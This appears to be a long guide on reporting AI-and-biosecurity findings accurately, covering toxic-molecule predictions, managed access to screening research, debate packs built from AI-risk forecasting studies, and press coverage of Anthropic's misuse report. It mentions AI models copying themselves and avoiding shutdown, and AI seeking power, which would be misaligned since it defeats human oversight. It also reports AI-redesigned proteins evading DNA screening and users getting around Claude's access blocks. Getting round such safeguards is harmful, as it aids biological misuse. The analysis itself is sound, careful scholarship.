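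That was a reasonable choice. Urbina and colleagues had worked in the field for years without considering misuse, so others in it probably needed the warning, and anyone skilled enough to repeat the work could have thought of it unaided. The drawback was that the idea also reached people outside the field, along with a memorable number.

Chemists objected that having the list was far from having a weapon. The Japan Times (2022) cited the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe's view that making and testing the molecules would probably not be worth the effort for an attacker. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* listed obstacles such as raw materials and manufacturing, which also help explain why AI alone has not produced miracle drugs.

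The predictions are also doubtful, and the most frightening ones have the weakest support. The model rated many of the new molecules as more toxic than known chemical weapons, but they were very different from the molecules its toxicity predictions were based on, and such models tend to be least reliable on unfamiliar molecules.

Neither number in the headline measures danger. The 40,000 molecules are those that scored within a threshold the team had chosen. A looser threshold would have produced more, and an attacker would need only one that worked. The six hours cover only the computer's running time, not the years spent building the software or the work that would have to follow.

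The 40,000 figure was reported more widely than its caveats. Asimov Press describes "doomsday headlines" in outlets from Vice to the Financial Times. The entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI System Generates 40,000 Potential Chemical Weapons in Hours* (2022), at least includes the word "potential". Sciencebase was a rare exception that put the doubt in its headline, *Whoops! AI might have invented 40000 new toxic nerve agents…but probably not*.

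In September 2026, more than four years after the paper, MIT Technology Review Japan ran an article on AI and biological weapons under the headline "the shock of 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours". Neither the headline nor the summary below it mentions that the toxicity was only predicted. Both also use a chemistry result to introduce a story about biology. The English original has no number in its headline, so the translation made the figure more prominent.

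A version with its limits attached is only slightly longer:

In 2022, researchers reported that a drug-discovery model had proposed 40,000 molecules it predicted to be highly toxic. Nobody made or tested them, and some chemists doubted that such a list would help an attacker much.

### Managed access to a screening study

Companies that sell synthetic DNA use software to compare orders with known dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, October 2025), Wittmann and colleagues examined whether AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software no longer recognised them. Thousands of the redesigned versions got through. A team from several organisations then developed and deployed updates that improved detection, though no such update catches everything.

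This work was done on computers, so it could not show whether the redesigned proteins would still be harmful. Some or most of them might not have been toxic, which means the claim "AI-designed toxins evade safety checks" overstates the finding. *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies* addresses this question in the laboratory without making a toxin, by testing harmless proteins in place of dangerous ones.

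The paper's general result is public, but its sensitive data and software are under managed access, meaning that people must apply to see them. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, runs the system. Applicants state who they are, where they work and why they want the material, and biosecurity experts review each request. The material is divided into tiers by how much harm it could do, so an applicant may get the data they need without the software. Successful applicants sign an agreement that limits how they use the material and who they share it with.

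Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the company gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. The endowment matters because a promise to share data "on request" can lapse when the scientist who made it changes jobs. To Microsoft's knowledge, this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

The same approach can cover AI tools and the data used to train them. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching access to a tool's level of risk and to evidence that the user is legitimate. It points out that managed access also allows oversight of how people use a tool, which is very hard once anyone can download it. Yassif, also writing for NTI, considers it an open question whether controls on training data should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a much broader range.

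Managed access has drawbacks. Someone must pay for the reviews, and universities tend to reward scientists for releasing software openly rather than for guarding it well. A researcher at a little-known institution may also find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose than one at a famous university. In a fair system, reviewers would publish their criteria, explain refusals and report how many applicants they turn down.

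### What open papers already contain

Managed access to one study does little if the same kind of information is freely available elsewhere. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much potentially dual-use content appears on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. They searched 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 for terms such as the names of dangerous agents, which left 2,361. An AI model, GPT-4.1, then scored each of the 1,000 most recent of these three times, from 0 to 5 on 17 kinds of concern. They flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on any one concern.

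The 23.2% applies only to papers that had already matched the search, so it would be badly wrong to write that "nearly a quarter of biology papers contain dual-use information". If those 1,000 papers are typical of the 2,361, the model would flag about 548 of them, or roughly 1% of the original 52,713. The search could have missed others. The average score in a check of 500 excluded papers was only 0.02, but it could be that low even if one in nine of them would be flagged.

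The count also depends heavily on which AI model does the scoring. A second model gave the same 1,000 papers an average of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's own scores were not very consistent either. On a standard measure of consistency, none of the 17 concerns reached 0.80, the usual minimum for reliable conclusions. Two of the least consistent were details relevant to weapons and ways of obtaining dangerous agents, the two a security official would care about most. No large group of human experts checked the scores.

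Sharma and colleagues are open about most of these limits. They examined only titles and abstracts, and they do not claim that the flagged papers are dangerous or that the scientists who wrote them were careless. A fair summary is that an automated search found possible dual-use content in about 1% of the papers, and nobody yet knows how much of it would help an attacker.

One of their proposals is to keep abstracts open and restrict detailed methods to verified researchers. That is sensible if most of the danger is in the methods, but the study didn't look at methods, so it can't show how much the restriction would reduce the danger. The abstracts that the model flagged would also stay public.

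Anyone who reports on the study also faces the attention problem. The totals are enough for a policy debate, and naming the highest-scoring papers would only help a malicious reader find them.

### When nobody outside can check

The strongest argument against secrecy is that it makes mistakes harder to correct. In 2013, scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, with the journal's agreement, because no treatment existed. Lewis and colleagues point out that this limited how many groups could work on one. It also kept the laboratories best placed to check the report from correcting it. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

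Secrecy also gives power to whoever holds the data. A company could announce that its model is dangerously capable, or that it is safe, and cite security as the reason for withholding the evidence. A scientist could use the same excuse to keep data from competitors. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the security concern is genuine.

One response is to let trusted reviewers see everything and publish their verdict. This works best when someone other than the claimant chooses the reviewers and the reviewers are free to publish a disagreement. For the paper on the 40,000 molecules, the reviewers saw the withheld details, but readers learned only that the journal had accepted it.

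Tiered access goes further, because critics can apply without being invited. It would probably have helped with the botulinum toxin, where the doubts came from other laboratories. One organisation still decides who qualifies, so it needs to be independent of the people making the claim.

Publishing outcomes without methods lets everyone check the reasoning. For instance, anyone can see from the Active Site trial's counts that its two groups differed by a single success, without knowing how to do the laboratory work. But readers can't tell from published counts whether a sample was contaminated or somebody recorded the results wrongly, so the counts work best alongside private review.

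These replies answer most of the objection when people put them into practice. If nobody independent has seen the evidence, a writer should describe the claim as unverified, however good the reason for secrecy. This applies to both reassuring and alarming claims, including those in companies' threat reports.

Readers should also know that something is missing. For the invented study of DNA orders, a note could read:

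We have left out how the testers disguised their orders, because that could help someone repeat the test for real. Two reviewers chosen by the journal have seen the full method and confirmed the figures given here. Researchers with a relevant project can apply to see it.

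## Build debate material for academic audiences

A briefing pack is the set of documents that participants read before a debate or deliberation. It gives a seminar the same facts to argue from, so that people who have read the whole of a study don't spend the hour correcting people who have read the headline. Making one takes six steps:

1. Choose a question on which there is some evidence, but not enough to settle it.
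2. Turn the question into a motion that could be wrong.
3. State the facts that both sides accept, with their dates and ranges.
4. Write the strongest case for each side, at about equal length.
5. List the findings that would change each side's mind.
6. Ask everyone for a private estimate before they read the pack, and again after the debate.

The most important questions, such as "Will AI cause a pandemic?", often make poor debates because no participant can bring evidence that would settle them. How a few hundred novices perform in a laboratory matters far less, but participants can check each other's claims about it. The debate material then has to explain the gap between laboratory performance and actual harm, or students may leave thinking they have debated the whole danger.

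### Write a motion that could be wrong

Society Speaks' *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Biological Design* (2026) is an online discussion, started in February and based on a report about scoring the risks of AI-designed viruses. Visitors can vote "agree", "disagree" or "unsure" on five claims. One is that misuse of AI in biology "could lead to bioweapons development" and that "strict regulations" are therefore needed. Another is that a scoring tool "may help balance innovation with safety".

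The bioweapons claim combines a prediction with a policy, so a person who thinks the danger is real but prefers voluntary standards can't express that view in a single vote. "Could" is true of almost anything possible, and "strict" has no agreed meaning. The claim about the tool is nearly impossible to oppose, because a tool that failed in most laboratories still "may help" in one. Two of the other claims praise AI's benefits for medicine and farming, which are irrelevant to whether the scoring works. People could agree with all five claims without learning anything about the tool.

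A more precise motion would be "Biosecurity reviewers who use the scoring tool agree with one another about a project's risk more often than those who don't." This could be false, and a small experiment could test it by giving both groups the same project descriptions. The result would matter to a funder considering requiring the tool. Accuracy needs a separate motion, because reviewers can agree on a wrong score.

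A motion about uplift should name the people, the task, the comparison, the date of the models and the size of the effect. Organisers should choose a size that informed people disagree about. If nearly everyone is 95% sure that AI helps at all, they will have a better debate about whether it doubles the success rate.

### Two meetings of experts

In June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, and the Future of Life Institute brought more than 50 experts from universities, companies and government to a roundtable in Washington. Participants had three short papers to read beforehand on the risks, the available safeguards, and how experts and the public frame the subject. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) includes the papers and reports that AI both spreads biological know-how and extends what specialists can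 do, that testing lags behind new models, and that several layers of defence could reduce the risk now. The organisers also drew up five policy options, which participants were not asked to endorse.

The report gives no votes or estimates. It attributes views to "several" participants and to "others", so readers can't tell whether two people or twenty doubted that AI had made much difference. Participants "broadly agreed" that AI and biology are reshaping the risk landscape, but only the breadth of that statement makes it compatible with the report's conclusion that many of the most serious routes to harm are speculative.

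The three papers suit a meeting held to collect policy ideas, but they lack the opposing cases a debate needs. Although they mention the studies that found little or no uplift, each paper surveys a topic and none argues that the risk is small. One of the three writers works for the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that helped fund the event. A teacher who reuses the papers should add a sceptical one and say who wrote each.

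RAND and NTI held a smaller workshop in Paris in February 2025, with about 25 experts. They sent out questionnaires in advance and ran three sessions, on danger thresholds, research priorities and cooperation. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted to move from broad scenarios to measurable indicators, even where nobody could calculate the full risk. They favoured "if-then" rules, which tie a trigger to a response decided beforehand. RAND's web page about the workshop, which has the same title, lists eight proposed actions, including international standards and risk communication that suits its audience.

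An if-then rule works well in a classroom because it separates two arguments that people tend to mix. For example, an invented rule might be "If AI doubles novices' success at a set laboratory task, developers must check who their users are." Students can disagree about whether AI has doubled the success rate or about whether checking users is a sensible response, but they have to say which. Questionnaires are also worth copying because people can record their views before they hear the most confident speaker.

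A later workshop offers a better model for students who already agree about the risk. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes how 22 participants worked in small teams over two days in January 2026. The teams proposed safeguards and identified how each might fail and what it would cost. This makes people look for faults in their own ideas, which an ordinary debate seldom does.

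### Whether argument moves experts

Most of the evidence on this comes from research on human extinction. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made and discussed forecasts in a four-stage process that Hadshar describes. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

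Karger and colleagues suggest that people forecasting distant events may look for confirmation of what they already believe, because they won't soon face the embarrassment of being wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were. These findings fit the explanation but don't prove it, because someone could reasonably expect AI to change little by 2030 and a great deal by 2100.

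Critics of the tournament had a simpler explanation, that the two sides had barely engaged with each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

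The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected quick forecasts on 33 of them.

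| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 11 sceptics | 11 concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Changed their forecast | 5 up, 4 down (and one corrected a typing error) | 6 down |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but the debate may not have been the cause. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI. The study had no comparison group that followed the news but skipped the debate, so it can't separate the effect of the debate from that of the news.

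Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap between the two sides. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other side had given for itself. This is a fairly weak test of understanding, though, and some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them.

Scholars who use the method in their own research report more changes of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% said they or their opponent had shifted, 24% said neither had, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. These are self-reports, so they may overstate the change. But one scholar explained that joint studies had shown when each person's intuition held. Participants in the 2023 project had no such results. New data may persuade people when argument doesn't,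 which is a good reason to choose a motion that somebody could test.

A teacher can judge a debate better by whether people can state the opposing case accurately and name the point on which they differ than by how many change sides. If experts barely changed their views after two months, a student who changes sides in an hour may simply have heard a good speaker.

### What the two sides disagreed about

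The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed more about how soon AI would cause harm, and how bad the harm would be, than about what AI would be able to do.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100? | 90% | 88% |
| Will AI kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100? | 1% | 32% |
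| Will AI cause one of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years? | 30% | 40% |
| When will AI replace humans as the main force shaping the future? | 2450 | 2045 |

The "very bad outcomes" include extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The two groups nearly agreed on that question after both the period and the harm were changed, so it is unclear which change mattered more. The question about 60% of humanity keeps the year 2100 and changes only the harm. The concerned group's figure on that question was 32 times the sceptics', compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe. But the difference between the groups grew from 20 to 31 percentage points, so the strict definition of catastrophe wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

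Rosenberg and colleagues trace the dispute to four expectations: how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The two groups formed these expectations from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group began from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

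Events before 2030 could settle very little of this disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The change is small partly because a person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also think there is more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise their estimate to 1%. That possibility alone would already make the risk more than 0.1%.

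The two groups also wanted different evidence. The sceptics' strongest cruxes were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned group's were mostly about research on making AI safe. A pack therefore needs a separate list of cruxes for each side. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues obtained 75 such questions for *Conditional Trees* by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. An organiser can do the same on a small scale by interviewing two or three people from each side before writing the pack.

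Debates about AI and biology may have better prospects. In the 2022 tournament, experts' and superforecasters' estimates differed much more for AI than for other dangers, including biological ones. A motion about laboratory work can also be resolved before 2100. In the institute's later biosecurity survey, forecasts narrowed after participants saw the Active Site results, although they had also seen one another's answers.

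### Collect estimates in private

Asking participants for estimates three times takes only a few minutes more than asking twice. The first estimates, given before anyone reads the pack, show participants' existing views. The second, given after reading, show the effect of the pack, including any slant in it, and the third show the effect of the debate. If the event lasts several weeks, a group that reads the pack but doesn't debate helps to distinguish the effect of the debate from that of the news.

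The answers should be private because people may adjust what they say depending on who is present. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a study of debates, reports that people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards the opponent's view than people who thought it was human. The cause is unclear, and being persuaded may have influenced whether they thought the opponent was an AI. Still, a student whose professor is arguing the other side has an obvious reason to be polite. Organisers can publish the answers without names, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* does with participants' forecasts, which it lists under aliases.

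Debate material should report how many people moved in each direction as well as the average. In the 2023 project, the sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so a careless writer could have reported either that sceptics grew more worried or that they grew less worried.

Estimates can also reveal contradictions. If a future study might support the motion, a person's answers should satisfy this equation:

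chance of the motion = (chance of a supportive result × chance of the motion given that result) + (chance of any other result × chance of the motion given that other result)

Suppose a student gives the motion a 40% chance of being true, thinks a supportive result is 50% likely, and would raise their estimate to 60% if they saw one. The supportive case contributes 30 of the 40 points, so the unsupportive case must contribute the other 10, and the student should drop to 20% if the result isn't supportive. If the student had said 90% instead of 60%, the supportive case alone would contribute 45 points, more than the total of 40. At least one of the student's answers would then have to change, and working out which one to change is often more useful than another round of speeches.

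### How debates fail

A practised debater can make the weaker case sound stronger, and a biologist can overwhelm a philosophy student with detail. It helps if the organisers write both cases themselves, ask a supporter of each to correct it, and have the speakers switch sides halfway through. Preparation can also be unequal. The 2023 project gave the sceptics extra reading on the dangers of AI and question sessions with experts on AI risk. This was sensible because they knew the subject less well, but it makes the study a better test of whether the case for concern persuades sceptics than of whether the sceptical case persuades people who are concerned.

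Some motions assume the point in dispute, such as "How should universities respond to the bioweapons threat that AI has created?" Exercises can do this too. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, by O'Prey and Teran, describes a February 2025 NTI event where senior leaders worked through a fictional pandemic that killed 60 million people after extremists used AI to engineer a virus. This is a good way to rehearse decisions, but it can't show whether such an attack is likely, because it assumes the attack has happened. A vivid story may also make the event seem more probable, so anyone who wants estimates should collect them before presenting the scenario.

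Specialists also use the same terms to mean different things. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) finds that different communities use "AI safety" in at least four senses. In biology, a computer scientist may call an AI-generated design successful when it scores well in computational tests, while a laboratory scientist waits until something grows in the lab. *Why They Disagree*, a study of podcast debates about AI risk, sorts disagreements into four kinds, and these categories also work for a seminar on novices and AI.

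| Kind of disagreement | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Is a biology undergraduate a "novice"? | Define the word in the motion |
| Fact | How many people finished the task? | Look it up in the study |
| Cause | Did people fail because of bad advice or unskilled hands? | Design an experiment |
| Morals | How much useful research is it right to restrict to prevent a rare disaster? | Discuss it openly, because no trial can answer it |

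A moderator who asks "Which kind is this?" can often end a quarrel about facts that was really about a word.

A debate on AI and biology can also fail by turning into a search for ways to cause harm. To prevent this, the list of what would change people's minds should contain results rather than the steps a harmful project is missing, and the moderator should stop any discussion of how to overcome a particular obstacle.

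### A sample pack on novices and laboratory work

A debate motion based on the Active Site trial could be about completing all three core tasks or about DNA assembly alone. Completing all three is closer to real harm, but only 6.6% of people without AI did so. By the standard formula, a new trial would need about 640 people to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if AI doubled that rate. About 16% of the AI group succeeded at DNA assembly, and a trial would need only about 220 people to have the same chance of detecting a doubling from that rate. The sample pack uses the DNA task because somebody might actually run a trial of that size.

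The pack leaves out two broader sources on AI and bioweapons. Both support concern about AI, but neither measures what a novice can do in a laboratory. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* cites assessments that models are "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, mainly by giving them information. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents could begin to operate specialised biology software.

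Motion: If Active Site repeated its 2025 trial with the best AI models of December 2026, novices with AI would complete the DNA assembly task at least twice as often as novices with only the internet.

In this motion, "novices" are people with little or no laboratory experience, and "complete" means that a sample passes a blind test within eight weeks. Everyone who joins the trial counts, including people who drop out. The motion is judged on the observed success rates, even though the true ratio could be somewhat higher or lower.

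Facts that both sides accept:

- In 2025, 12 of the 77 people with AI completed the task (16%). The group without AI did slightly better.
- Of the people with AI, 56 had asked for the right materials, but only 29 of them began their last attempt with a workable plan. The 12 who succeeded were among those 29.
- Wrong advice from the models explains some of the bad plans. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered.
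- The task used harmless materials in a stocked laboratory. Completing it is a long way from making a weapon.

The side in favor can argue that in 2025, bad advice stopped many novices before their lack of skill could. Nearly half of the people who had asked for the right materials went into their last attempt with a plan that couldn't work. Of those with a workable plan, 41% finished. Newer models give better advice and cope better with badly worded questions, so more people should get as far as the task, start with a workable plan, and receive useful help when something goes wrong. People without AI will have much the same websites and videos as before, so most of the improvement will be in the AI group.

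The case against is that a workable plan isn't enough, since 17 of the 29 people who had one still failed. If all 56 had had one and 41% of them had finished, the total would have been 23 of 77, or 30%, which is short of the more than 31% needed to double the rate of the group without AI. Even the 41% may be too high, because people who planned well were perhaps more capable anyway. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the ability to carry out a procedure and fix problems at the bench is what counts. Both groups in 2025 also found YouTube more helpful than any other resource.

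Findings that should change minds:

| Finding | Who should reconsider |
|---|---|
| In a planning exercise with no laboratory work, novices with a 2026 model produce workable plans no more often than novices without one | Supporters, because the new models' better advice isn't reaching users |
| Novices who receive a workable plan but no AI succeed no more often than the 2025 group without AI | Supporters, because planning wasn't the main obstacle |
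| Novices with a 2026 model nearly all produce workable plans, and far more than 41% of them then finish | Opponents, because better advice helps more than the 2025 results suggested |
| In a new trial with at least 220 people, the AI group's success rate is at least double, or falls short of it | Whichever side predicted the other result |

Private estimates, before reading, after reading and after the debate:

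1. What percentage of novices would complete the task with only the internet?
2. What percentage would complete it with AI as well?
3. How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that the motion is correct?
4. After the debate only: what was the other side's best argument?

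## Write for the press and general readers

Newspaper readers can't ask what a sentence means, as participants in a debate can, and many see only the headline. Other journalists may shorten the story further without opening the original study. Two findings from 2026, one about a chat model and one about biological design tools, were retold often enough to show which details tend to get lost.

### Anthropic's five cases

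Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) came out on 10 September and covers misuse ranging from hacking to dating scams. The part on biology describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. The scientists had all evaded the company's block on users in their countries.

- One group wanted help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more dangerous. Claude's safeguards blocked these requests. The people who supplied the group's access got back in within days of a ban, and Claude later helped to edit the group's research papers.
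- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The safeguards confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that most of their help was clerical.
- Another user had Claude draft a whole grant application in about an hour. It concerned the virus family that includes smallpox, and focused on weakening a virus.
- The last two cases involved venoms and toxins. One project's stated goal was new painkillers and antidepressants. The safeguards let most of this work through by design, because they target known weapons.

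Anthropic banned the accounts but did not name the institutions or countries, and it did not assert that the scientists intended harm. It chose these cases because they were notable. When it checked 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The caveat that the cases were not evidence of imminent threats appears only in the conclusions, so a journalist who stopped reading after the fifth and last case would have missed it.

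### Three explainers

Bettelheim and Owens, writing for Axios the next day, quoted that caveat and kept the words "potential" and "could". But they opened with that week's "dire warnings" about AI destroying humanity, under the headline "How AI makes biological research more dangerous". Their account of the five cases is fair, but the opening and headline encourage readers to see the cases as early signs of a catastrophe.

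The physician Céline Gounder (2026) published an explainer, *Anthropic report*, on the day of the report. She kept the wording "could have supported" and usefully added the views of outside experts. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, pointed out that the viruses and toxins in question are existing public health threats, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. Armed forces also fund research to protect their own troops. Researchers who evade a block may want secrecy, or they may just want the best tools for their careers.

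Katelyn Jetelina's newsletter, which Portside reprinted a week later, kept a different caveat, that AI had only sped up access to knowledge and someone would still have to do the physical work. But it introduced the cases by saying that "some people are already trying to use AI to do harm", which Anthropic had specifically declined to claim.

Most of the errors came from compressing each case into a sentence or two.

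| Anthropic's report | Later version | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early plans to study how bird flu adapts to mammals | Gounder: a scientist trying to make a strain better suited to spreading between people | Overstates: mammals became people |
| A grant application focused on weakening a virus | Gounder: altering viruses so they could better dodge immune defences | Overstates: reverses the stated aim |
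| A venom catalogue meant for new medicines, which could also yield harmful compounds | Jetelina: a catalogue and a system to make toxins more harmful | Overstates: drops the medical aim |
| Safeguards that let much of the work through | Gounder's subheading: Anthropic "blocked five concerning chats" | Understates how much help Claude gave |

Gounder's text also contains what looks like a stray editing note about a bullet point on someone trying to "optimize lethal toxins". If it is an editing note, an earlier draft was more alarming, and somebody checked it against the report and toned it down. The lines on bird flu and smallpox needed the same check.

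### "Possible" and "blocked"

Several news organisations hedged their headlines with the word "possible", including CBS News in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) and The New York Times in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. But "possible efforts to build biological weapons" is still a claim about what the scientists may have been trying to do. "Research that could support weapons development" is a claim about what someone could do with the results, so it can be true of a vaccine study even if nobody involved has ever thought about weapons.

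Other outlets dropped the hedge altogether. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, was also unhedged. The article later quoted an Anthropic manager who called it "an incredibly nuanced situation", but that doesn't correct the headline.

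The word "blocked", by contrast, understates how much help the scientists got. Anthropic's safeguards fully blocked the original requests in only one of the five cases. In the others, the scientists got at least some of the help they wanted, and the company banned them afterwards. The sentence "Anthropic blocked efforts to build bioweapons" makes this mistake and also overstates what the scientists were doing. McPhillips wrote more accurately, in the first sentence of *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, that the company blocked accounts.

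A headline can also mislead by putting two true things side by side. The full headline of FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* continues with "development, Iran-linked cases". The Iran-linked cases Anthropic reported concerned surveillance, malware and tracking ships. Anthropic did not name the countries in the biology cases, but readers may have taken the headline to mean that Iran was one of them.

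Descriptions of the cases kept changing as writers used the cases to introduce other stories. In the summary above its September article, MIT Technology Review Japan wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged users asking its model how to make dangerous pathogens. By October, *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) had described five requests for "help enhancing pathogens or toxins". That phrase avoids the word "weapons", but it doesn't fit the application about weakening a virus.

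### The AI-designed viruses

The second finding came from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, reported in the journal Science on 6 August, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) described using AI to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They based the designs on a well-known natural bacteriophage and tested nearly 300 of them. Sixteen of them, or about one in 18, worked and infected a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*.

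The viruses were new, but the AI drew on natural ones to design them. One had a genome about 93% similar to those of known natural viruses, and some guidelines treat anything below 95% as a new species. A mixture of the designed viruses also overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus, while a mixture of its natural relatives did not. That could eventually help doctors treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

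The study did not test whether AI could design a virus that infects people. King and colleagues point to earlier work in which leaving certain viruses out of the training data prevented one of the models from designing human viruses. They still think the ability to generate new virus genomes raises important safety and security questions, and they advise anyone designing whole genomes to consult safety and security specialists throughout a project.

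Scientific American reported near the top of its article that scientists had used AI to generate new viruses. It said this "landmark first" could lead to new antimicrobial drugs but "may pose immense danger to human health", and only then explained that the viruses were bacteriophages. Readers who stopped early might think scientists had made viruses dangerous to people. The concern is that someone might adapt the method, and the warning would have been clearer if it had named the method as the possible danger.

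CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* (2026) has the most accurate headline of the group. It gives the type of virus, the result and the concern, in that order. Its one weakness is the word "bacteriophage", which many general readers won't know. The article also shows readers where the danger would begin by quoting experts who say that nobody should use such data to generate viruses that infect people, animals or plants.

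*Large genome models used to design new viruses* said early on that all the viruses were closely related to an existing one but had features that would be hard to evolve. This is a good example for a short summary to follow because readers told only one of these facts might misjudge how new the viruses were.

In *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) helpfully reports that the models generated about 700,000 potential designs, from which the researchers chose 285 to test. But the passage ends, "We can all imagine the negative uses," which leaves readers to guess how large the danger is. Most can't guess accurately because they don't know how much harder it would be to design a human virus.

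In their September article, Bettelheim and Owens described the study as the first use of AI to create "an organism not seen in nature". They called it a synthetic virus but didn't say in that passage that it infects bacteria. In an article about bioweapons, leaving that out makes the virus seem more dangerous than it is.

Journalists can also exaggerate the benefit. In April, The New York Times had described the same project as designing a virus that destroys "harmful bacteria", although the bacteria in the tests were harmless. The work was public before Science published the paper, and Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* had explained the 16 viruses by then. Readers who saw the story in April and again when the paper came out could easily have thought there were two breakthroughs.

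A fair short version would be:

Researchers have used AI to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. They tested nearly 300 designs on a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria. The study did not involve viruses that infect people, but some experts want limits to stop anyone from using the method to make them.

### Chatbot transcripts on the front page

On 29 April 2026, The New York Times published an investigation based on more than a dozen conversations between scientists and chatbots. The Star reprinted it as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). The article begins with David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test its product. A chatbot's plan for an attack shook him so much that he went for a walk to clear his head.

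The seventh paragraph says that a major biological catastrophe "remains unlikely, most experts say". The fourteenth gives the companies' reply that the chats did not contain enough detail to let anyone cause harm. The readers who most need these caveats are the least likely to get that far.

The transcripts are evidence of capability. They show that models produced plans that some specialists found alarming, but they don't show that the plans would work or that a person with a search engine would have done worse. The article includes one real case involving AI. Indian police accused a physician of plotting a poison attack and said the suspect had sought advice from chatbots. This is evidence of use but not of uplift, because OpenAI maintained that the information was already online.

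The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts, whose replies varied more than the headline suggests. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins found some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought that logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, was among the scientists who doubted that beginners could follow such instructions, and compared making a virus to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. But he worried about what experienced people could do with AI. The headline, about "scientists" and "bots", leaves out this useful disagreement over who would benefit.

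The article also reports that a study backed by AI companies found that chatbots aren't particularly helpful for the complex tasks needed to make a virus. This is probably the Active Site trial, which was too small to rule out a doubling, so "found no clear benefit" would be more accurate.

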